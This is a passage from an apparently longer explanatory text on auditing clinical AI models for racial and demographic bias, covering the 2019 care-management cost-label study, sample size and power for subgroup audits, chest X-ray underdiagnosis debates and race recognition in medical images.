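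How large a gap should prompt action is therefore partly a clinical question. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* notes that a gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may matter more or less than one between 0.70 and 0.60. It suggests asking whether the model meets a minimum acceptable standard in every group, instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. It adds that unequal benefit can be a problem even when every group gains, because models tend to deteriorate after deployment and the groups that gained least may be the first to stop benefiting.

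## Audits on patient records

Faulty labels are common in patient records because a record contains only what clinicians noticed, ordered and billed for. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded diagnoses, even if they are very ill. The best-known fairness audit in medicine, from 2019, examined the model mentioned earlier, which used cost as a stand-in for health needs.

### The care-management algorithm

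Many large US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people a year in the United States when the audit appeared.

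Outside researchers can rarely examine such software because its makers keep it private. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access through a large academic hospital to one widely used algorithm's scores, its inputs, the label it predicted and what later happened to the patients. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They used self-reported race, put everyone who identified as Black in the Black group, and left other groups out of the main comparison.

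The health system selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for automatic enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

Not all fairness criteria can hold at once when outcome rates differ, so the researchers chose the one closest to the algorithm's purpose. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney function, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

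The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap came from the label, which was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. Measured against that label, the algorithm looked fair:

| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

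Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Cost had seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker patients usually cost more. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect of people who get care late.

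Patients with insurance can still face obstacles to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, jobs, childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and mistrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

### What a different label changed

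To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same kinds of input, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

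| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected. The selected group also had more illness, but the model predicted spending less accurately.

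The same study reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, from a simulation. The researchers started with the patients the commercial algorithm had placed above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illness in the year, information no model can have in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve in practice.

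Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A trial version with a label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

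The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. People who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses, so the study may have understated the gap. The laboratory results are less affected by this problem, although they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered. The comparison also depends on the health systems' assumption that patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

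### How an audit can pass a biased model

Label bias occurs when errors in a label, such as a recorded diagnosis, differ between groups. An audit that uses the same label as the model will usually miss it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 200 who are ill, and doctors have diagnosed 90% of the ill patients in group A, 60% in group B, and no healthy patients in either. The model flags 80% of ill patients with a diagnosis and 20% of those without one. An audit based on diagnoses would find that the model catches 80% of cases in both groups, but it actually catches 74% of ill patients in group A and 56% in group B.

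| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients with a diagnosis | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, with a diagnosis | 144 | 96 |
| Flagged, without a diagnosis | 4 | 16 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74% | 56% |

The auditor sees no gap in sensitivity, although the true gap is 18 points. Checking calibration does not reveal the problem either, because a model that matched the records perfectly would give average risks of 18% and 12%, when the true rate is 20% in both groups. The auditor might conclude that the disease is rarer in group B. Reweighting, which Pfohl and colleagues proposed for explaining gaps, does not help here because it assumes the same labels are correct.

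A second measure of the outcome, taken from a different part of the record, exposed the fault in the care-management algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a way to compare candidate labels before choosing one, using a measure of how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when predicted total cost defined the high-risk patients, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16, when predicted chronic conditions defined them.

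The choice of inputs also matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this choice in the care-management case. A patient's distance from the nearest clinic, for instance, may help predict spending but reveal little about illness. Adding it to a cost model could improve the measured accuracy while steering program places toward people who already have easy access to care.

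Automated checks for label bias can fail without warning. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit procedure and tested it on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true cause of every gap. One step classifies whether a gap comes from the model or from bad labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers gave it the wrong input columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed. With real patients, an auditor would not know which columns to use.

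Ziad Obermeyer, the first author of the 2019 study, argued in written evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives that proper evaluation can catch and prevent a range of racial biases if it uses data that represent the whole population and are new to the model (*Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, 2025). He has a stake in such evaluation because he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that is building an evaluation service with the American Heart Association. He also described AI as "quite easy to regulate", because anyone with suitable data can check its predictions. However, the care-management algorithm in his own study predicted cost well for both groups, and a regulator who checked only those predictions would have approved it. KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode on the industry's progress since the study, stressed that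 the context around the data determines whether a model is useful and fair.

### An audit inside one hospital system

The 2019 study was a research project with rare access, so a 2022 audit at Stanford gives a better idea of what a hospital faces when it checks models it might use. The audit covered two models that help staff decide which patients to approach about advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient wants near the end of life. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. It uses 46 inputs to estimate the risk of death within 12 months. Stanford built the other, which uses 13,189 inputs to predict death in three to 12 months. Neither uses race as an input.

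The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, and counted "no" as a positive label. They used this question because waiting a year to see who died would have taken too long. The question is quick to answer but unreliable. In earlier studies, it identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who went on to die.

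Stanford's own model runs only on patients in hospital, so the team audited only the Epic model in primary care. It compared the two models on hospitalised cancer patients and general hospital patients. The most striking gap was among the cancer patients. The Epic model flagged 27% of those with a positive label. Of those patients, 22 were Hispanic or Latino with their race listed as "Other", and the model flagged two of them (9%) and none of the 13 men. Clinicians gave positive labels to this group about as often as to everyone else, so the labels showed no obvious bias. But the team could not tell whether the model had underestimated these patients' risk or the clinicians had overestimated it.

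The small numbers are another reason for caution. An exact 95% interval for none of 13 runs from zero to about 25%, and for two of 22 it runs from 1% to 29%, which includes the overall figure of 27%. The team used a bootstrap, which resamples the patients at random and measures how much the result varies. For none of 13, this method wrongly shows no uncertainty, because every new sample also contains no flagged patients. Some patients also appeared in the data more than once. The finding is a good reason to collect more data on these men, but it is not yet firm evidence that the model fails them.

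Looking at sex and ethnicity together did matter. The Epic model showed no gap between men and women overall, so an auditor who compared only men with women would have missed the 13 men.

The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. Preparing and analysing data took 48 hours. Asking clinicians for labels took 24 hours, and organising chocolate as an incentive for them to reply took another 24. The clinicians spent only nine hours answering. The team estimated that repeating the audit would take about 75 hours. Much of the calendar time went on waiting for replies and arranging access to data held by different departments.

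After seeing the results, ten clinicians and programme leaders answered a survey. All ten said that performance by group would affect their decision to use a model. Eight named the poor quality of demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, six named poor data quality in general, and five named lack of access to data. The team also lost many labels when linking records. In the two hospital settings, it lost about a quarter of them from the Epic comparison and nearly half from the Stanford one.

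### Why "no significant gap" is weak evidence of fairness

The uncertainty in a model's sensitivity for a group depends on how many of the group's patients have the outcome. If a model flags 24 of 30 such patients, its sensitivity is 80%, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 14 percentage points either way. The margin is the same whether the 30 came from a group of 100 patients or 10,000. With 30 such patients in each of two groups, the margin on the gap between them is wider, about 20 points, because it includes the error from both.

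An audit of an intensive care model shows how this can mislead. The model, P-WIN, warns that a child in intensive care may soon need an emergency measure such as resuscitation or a breathing tube. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 90-day test at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in which staff did not see the model's alerts. P-WIN detected 73% of 99 emergencies one to 24 hours ahead, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing automated tool.

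P-WIN's sensitivity was 83% for White patients (95% interval 72% to 93%) and 57% for Black patients (33% to 81%). It missed 17% of emergencies in White patients and 43% in Black patients. If the model were equally sensitive in both groups, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time (p = .07). By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below .05. The paper reports that P-WIN "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

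The data do not support that description. The two reported intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from just below zero to about 52 points, twice the 26 points observed. If the true gap were 26 points, a study of this size would have reached significance only about half the time. It could have reliably detected only a gap of about 37 points or more. The 99 emergencies also happened to just 62 patients, of whom 15 were Black and 29 White, so a few children had a large influence on the result.

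Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge that small numbers limited their fairness tests and call for further testing over a longer period. They also report that an earlier assessment, on patients from 2021 and 2022, found no racial bias. Even 57% is higher than the existing tool's sensitivity across all patients, so P-WIN may well be an improvement for Black children too. The gap alone doesn't justify rejecting the model, but it is a reason to keep measuring before anyone calls the model fair.

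An auditor needs a different test to show that two groups are treated nearly equally. The auditor first decides how large a gap would be clinically acceptable, say five points. The result supports near equality only if the whole interval for the gap lies within five points of zero. P-WIN's result is inconclusive by this standard, as most results in small groups will be.

### Planning the sample for each group

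An auditor can work out in advance what a dataset is able to show. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a study would have a good chance of finding, usually 80%. For a gap in sensitivity between two groups, Roy and colleagues use this formula:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smaller group, and p is the sensitivity that the auditor expects. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. The formula treats the groups as equal in size, so it is slightly pessimistic when one is much larger. With an expected sensitivity of 80%, it gives:

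| Patients with the outcome in each group | Margin of error for one group | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 50 points |
| 30 | ±14 points | 29 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | 16 points |
| 250 | ±5 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 5 points |

To halve the smallest gap it can detect, an audit needs four times as many patients. For rare outcomes and small groups, the totals soon become impractical. If 5% of patients have the outcome and a group makes up 10% of a hospital's patients, finding 250 cases in that group takes 5,000 of its members and 50,000 patients overall.

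The Stanford team calculated sample sizes only for each setting as a whole. It needed just 19 hospitalised cancer patients to estimate overall calibration with the precision it wanted. Such a target does not ensure that smaller groups include enough patients, and many of the subgroup results were based on fewer than ten.

A developer can meet the conventional target for sample size and still produce a model that is much less dependable for some racial groups, even if the labels are unbiased. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, developed a way to predict how uncertain a new model's risk estimates will be for different patients. In one example, a model for acute kidney injury, the conventional calculation gave a minimum of 511 patients. Even with 795, the 95% interval around a patient's estimated risk would be 13 percentage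 points wide on average for White patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. The chance of putting a patient on the wrong side of the treatment threshold would average 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients.

Roy and colleagues used their simulated patients to show how badly raw gaps and significance tests can disagree. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups defined in 15 ways, including race, age, income and housing. Their measure was the larger of two gaps, the one in sensitivity and the one in false positive rate. Four of the groupings illustrate the pattern:

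| Grouping | Largest gap, average | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was statistically significant less often, because the smallest of the five racial groups had only about nine patients with the outcome. Neither the age gap nor the sex gap was significant, but the age gap was more than three times as large as the sex gap, a difference that would be missing from an audit that reported only p-values.

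Dividing patients by both race and insurance left about three patients with the outcome in the smallest group. The minimum detectable effect was then 102 points, larger than any gap could be. The Stanford result shows why auditors want to examine such combinations, but in most datasets they can only describe what they see.

The minimum detectable effect is a planning aid, and the simulation suggests that auditors shouldn't use it as a strict cut-off. Roy and colleagues class a grouping as underpowered if its gap is below its minimum detectable effect, which is true of 12 of the 15 groupings. Several of these 12 still had statistically significant gaps in all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the formula counts only patients with the outcome, while the measured gap can also come from false positives, which occur among the more numerous patients without it.

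### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a statistically significant gap by chance. If a model has no real gaps and the auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 15 groupings and 16 diseases, Roy and colleagues had 240 comparisons. If no real gaps existed, about 12 of them would be expected to be false alarms.

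They calculated each p-value with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among patients with the same outcome, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported as significant.

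The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. With five comparisons, the limits are .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05. If the p-values are .004, .015, .028, .07 and .50, the third is the last to fall below its limit, so the auditor reports the first three gaps. The older Bonferroni correction would set the limit at .01 for every p-value, and the auditor would report only the first gap.

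Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find, especially in the smallest groups, whose p-values are rarely very low. The P-WIN paper reports five comparisons by sex, race, ethnicity and insurance. Its gap of 26 points between White and Black patients had a p-value of .07, and would look even less noteworthy after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When a missed gap could lead to deaths, an auditor can limit the harm by choosing a few comparisons in advance on clinical grounds and publishing every gap with its confidence interval, significant or not.

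### How often researchers report audits

Published models often come without a formal assessment of fairness. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, searched in November 2023 for highly cited papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None of the 23 cardiovascular papers or 22 COVID-19 papers they found reported a fairness metric. They had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because fairness metrics were already well known by the time those papers were written.

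The figure of zero slightly overstates the lack of audits. Rountree and colleagues add that comparisons of performance across groups, such as AUROC by sex or race, were "somewhat common", and comparing AUROC by race is a basic audit. They rarely found a discussion of what the differences meant for fairness. The review covers only two diseases and only influential papers, so its results may not hold for clinical models in general.

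Models on the market are not clearly better documented. Obermeyer cites reviews of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The reviews found that many devices relied on fairly small datasets from a single site and came with limited information on bias.

Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about how to use the metrics. In 18 of the 24 papers that had data on race or ethnicity, one group made up more than half of the study population. Seven of the COVID-19 papers on the general population did not consider race or ethnicity. Three of these seven cited a shortage of diverse data, and one assumed that everyone in the study was White.

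But a group's share of the data matters less for an audit than the number of its members who have the outcome. One cardiovascular study in the review used more than nine million patient records, and over 85% of the patients were White or had no recorded ethnicity. The rest could still number more than a million, which is enough to audit many groups precisely. A hospital with 20 cases in a group has too few for a precise audit, but it can run the audit for longer or pool its records with other hospitals that record race in a comparable way.

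## Audits of models that read medical images

Auditors of chest X-ray models usually have data from more patients than a single hospital does, because several institutions have released hundreds of thousands of images for public research. The labels are less dependable because software assigned most of them by searching radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease, so their accuracy depends on both what the radiologist wrote and how the software processed it. Many such models are already on the market. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

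### The underdiagnosis study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues examined whether standard X-ray models wrongly classify some groups of patients as healthy more often than others. They trained models on three public datasets, first on each dataset separately and then on all three combined.

| Collection | Hospital and years | Images | Patients |
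|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Only the MIMIC-CXR data included race and insurance, so the racial results come from one Boston hospital. Patients reported their own race, but these data covered only those admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images had no recorded race. Of the rest, 68% came from White patients, 19% from Black, 6% from Hispanic and 3% from Asian patients.

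The audit used the label "no finding", which means the report mentioned none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels "no finding". Researchers call this the false positive rate for "no finding", although it is a false negative rate for disease. The overdiagnosis rate is the share of patients without a recorded disease whom the model classifies as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focused on underdiagnosis because a hospital might use such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, and a patient wrongly labeled "no finding" would wait longer.

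The models received only the images. Each used one threshold for all patients, set to maximise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a single number with a maximum of 1. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The gaps were often wider for patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than White women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In the National Institutes of Health data, underdiagnosis was instead more common among men and patients over 80, but the NIH hospital admits only patients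 with illnesses it is studying.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that if the models were merely less accurate for these groups, both errors would be more common. They concluded that the models were selectively missing disease.

### Disease rates, thresholds and label errors

Two critiques followed in *Nature Medicine*. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) called for audits to account for confounders, which are other differences between groups that also affect performance. Age is one example, since older patients have more disease.

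Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black patients. Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues said a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal errors when groups differ this much.

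For example, suppose that 21% of one group and 15% of another have no disease, as in the rates for younger women, and that an ambiguous shadow is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. A patient with the shadow then has a 52% chance of being healthy in the first group and a 41% chance in the second. A model that labels patients healthy when this chance is above 50% would clear everyone with the shadow in the first group and nobody with it in the second. The first group would have a higher rate of underdiagnosis and a lower rate of overdiagnosis, which is the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as evidence of selective bias.

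The model could do this only if the image revealed the patient's group, or something associated with it, such as age. Otherwise, if the groups differed only in disease rates (the label shift described earlier), their error rates would be equal at a shared threshold. The mix of diseases may also differ between groups. Underdiagnosed patients in the 2021 study were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs, so a group with more lesions could have more missed disease even if the model treated lesions the same way in every group.

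Label errors are harder to correct. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are ill, and doctors overlooked 40 of the ill patients in group B. Judged against the doctors' labels, a perfect model would seem to make no errors in group A and raise 40 false alarms in group B. A model that copied the doctors' omissions would seem perfect in both groups. Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that the 2021 study had this weakness because it drew its test images at random from the same data as its training images. They added that CheXpert's automatic "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 when compared with radiologists' labels. But overlooked disease alone cannot make a fair model show the 2021 pattern, because it would make overdiagnosis look higher in the underserved group, and the study found it lower.

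Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a single reply to both critiques. In their original paper, they had already acknowledged that separate thresholds could equalise underdiagnosis, but warned that these could create large gaps in overdiagnosis, would be imprecise for small groups and would require the hospital to know each patient's group. They had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because patients whom a model misses are harmed either way.

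The dispute does not change the basic observation that models built in the usual way, with the same threshold for every group, cleared a larger share of Black and Hispanic patients whose records showed disease. The study did not establish that the models had learned or amplified doctors' bias, and later work suggests that much of the gap had other causes. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that such gaps tend to disappear when researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of disease. The remedy depends on the cause, because a new threshold may fix a gap that comes from disease rates, but biased labels require doctors to reread the images.

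### Recognising race from an image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally assume they cannot do themselves. The study compared Asian, Black and White patients, and left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently.

The best models predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. Models also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUROC 0.87 to 0.96), X-rays of the neck (0.92) and mammograms (0.81). The researchers then tried to find out what information the models were using.

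| Information available to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

None of the obvious physical differences came close to explaining the result. In most cases a model could do almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Some models still performed well after filtering removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray.

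A competing explanation is that hospitals take images of different groups in different ways. A technician can X-ray a standing patient from behind or bring a portable machine to a patient in bed, and the images look different. If one racial group is more often X-rayed in bed, a model can use that difference to infer race. Lotter, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), found that such technical factors contribute to race recognition and that reducing their influence reduces underdiagnosis bias. Gichoya and colleagues had considered this possibility, but their models still recognised race when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital. That test does not rule out differences in how staff position patients in front of the same machine.

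Models may also identify race from the brightness of an image's pixels. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a model could do this using only the number of pixels at each brightness level, which contains no information about anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen cite the study as showing that it can. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness was useless for identifying race, so the information must be in how brightness is distributed. Scanner settings or differences between bodies could affect that distribution.

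*RadDiff* (2026) introduces a tool that describes in words how two sets of images differ. Its developers trained a model on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, and compared the images of White and Asian patients. They concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race recognition. The comparison supports a role for such factors, but the tool's descriptions do not measure how much each difference contributes to race recognition. It remains unclear how well models could recognize race if hospitals took every image in the same way.

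### Encoding race and using it

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different racial groups. They also wrote that they had established no new performance gaps. Their claim combines two separate findings, that models can learn to recognise race and that other models perform unequally by race. These findings don't show that recognising race causes the unequal performance.

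An image model usually has an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which combines the features into a disease score. Suppose one feature measures haziness in the lungs and another measures overall brightness, which differs between racial groups. A researcher could then recover race from the features. If the disease score is 3 × haziness + 0 × brightness, the model encodes race through brightness but doesn't use brightness in the diagnosis. If the weight on brightness were 1, two patients with equally hazy lungs could get different scores because of a feature that correlates with race. Researchers call this a demographic shortcut.

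To test whether a disease model encodes race, researchers usually freeze its encoder and train a new final layer to predict race from its features. Sutariya and Petersen did this and got an AUROC of only 0.64, far below the results of models trained from the start to recognise race. The two experiments also used different data and racial groups, but the comparison suggests that a disease model retains much less information about race than its images contain.

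Testing for use is more difficult. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, combined four methods on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR:

- Test-set resampling draws patients so that the racial groups have similar ages and disease rates. Any gap that remains must have another cause.
- Transfer learning is the frozen-encoder test, which measures how much information about race the features contain.
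- Multitask learning trains one model to predict disease and patient characteristics together, for comparison with a model trained only on disease.
- Model inspection looks for the directions in which the features vary most, and checks whether those that separate ill from healthy patients also separate racial groups.

Sutariya and Petersen report that small but statistically significant differences between racial groups remained in the features after accounting for confounders. However, the disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned a link between race and disease. They infer that the disease models had learned racial shortcuts only to a minor degree, if at all.

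*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* presents a further method, which checks whether performance gaps grow as a model encodes a patient characteristic more strongly. If they do, the model is probably using the characteristic. If the gaps stay the same as encoding varies, a shortcut is a less likely cause. The paper demonstrated the method on the National Institutes of Health X-rays, which come with age and sex but not race, so the demonstration could not test for a racial shortcut. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction between encoding and use to newer models.

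### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

Developers can try to remove a shortcut from a model, for example by penalising errors in the group it serves worst or by training it to discard demographic information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined such corrections in models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin images. The models' features contained information about patients' demographics across tasks and types of image. Everyday AI reported that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. That pattern is consistent with shortcuts but does not prove that the models used them, because a characteristic such as age is both visible in an X-ray and strongly related to disease.

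The corrections closed gaps when the researchers tested the models on data like those used in training, but did not reliably do so at new sites. Suppose, for example, that an older machine at one hospital, used mostly for group B, lowers disease scores by 10 points. Developers correct the model by adding 10 points whenever an image appears to come from group B. At a second hospital, where everyone is scanned on the same machine, the correction creates a 10-point gap in the opposite direction.

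Sutariya and Petersen tried changing the images instead of the model. They trained on 34,400 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and tested on 51,627 from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. Lung cropping cuts the picture to a rectangle around the lungs, lung masking blanks out almost everything else, and contrast equalisation evens out the shades of grey. The table gives their results on CheXpert.

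| Change to the image | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average racial gap in disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Lung masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast equalisation | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

The researchers recommend cropping because it reduced the encoding of race with little loss of accuracy. It also slightly narrowed the performance gap between racial groups, although the paper gives no margin of error for the gaps. Masking reduced encoding the most but left the gap unchanged, while contrast equalisation narrowed the gap without reducing encoding. In this experiment, therefore, how strongly a model encoded race was a poor predictor of how unequally it performed.

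The gaps in the original data ranged from 0.028 to 0.035, and those at the new hospital were about twice as large. Part of the increase may come from the test sets, since the researchers balanced diseases across racial groups only in the original one. In MIT's article, Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the 2024 study, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. A hospital with few patients from some groups may not have enough, and would at least need to repeat the audit on its own images before relying on fairness results from elsewhere.

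### Foundation models

Developers train foundation models on large, varied datasets, and others adapt them to particular tasks. Hospitals with little data are the most likely to use them. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) audited one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. A tuberculosis detector built with the model's features and only 45 X-rays had reached an AUROC of 0.95. But outside users could obtain only the features, not retrain the encoder that produced them, so they could not remove any bias it contained.

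The audit used 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients. It compared three disease detectors built on the foundation model with an ordinary model trained on CheXpert. Of 12 comparisons of features between men and women or between racial groups, ten showed significant differences in the foundation model, compared with four in the ordinary one.

The study measured performance as sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the foundation-model detectors' scores for Black patients were 10.7% to 11.6% below the detectors' average across groups. If the average were 0.60, for example, a score 11% lower would be about 0.53. For "no finding", the scores for women were 6.8% to 7.8% below average. The detectors also performed worse overall than the ordinary model.

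This is stronger evidence of a faulty model than the 2021 study offered, because the researchers resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates. Label errors could still explain part of the gap. The researchers also tested only one foundation model on one hospital's patients, so the result doesn't show that foundation models are generally less fair.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports. A 2025 audit, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, applied the "no finding" test to one such model on MIMIC-CXR. Underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 members in the data, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, and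 disease rates differ greatly between these ages, so the objection of Bernhardt and colleagues still applies. More data of the same kind would not reveal the cause of the gap.

### A cancer benchmark with few Black patients

*BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that detect pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans from six collections. None of the models had trained on these scans. A language model extracted patients' race, age and other details from clinical documents, but race was unknown for about 65% of scans. The paper describes racial disparities as "severe and systemic" and reports sensitivity near zero for Black and Pacific Islander patients in most of the leading models.

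The racial comparison comes mainly from Merlin, a collection from Stanford. The published percentages imply how many patients with tumours were in each group.

| Group in Merlin | Implied number with tumours | Sensitivity of MedNeXt, the best model overall |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 40% |
| Asian | 11 | 60% |
| Black | 2 | 0% |
| Pacific Islander | 1 | 0% |

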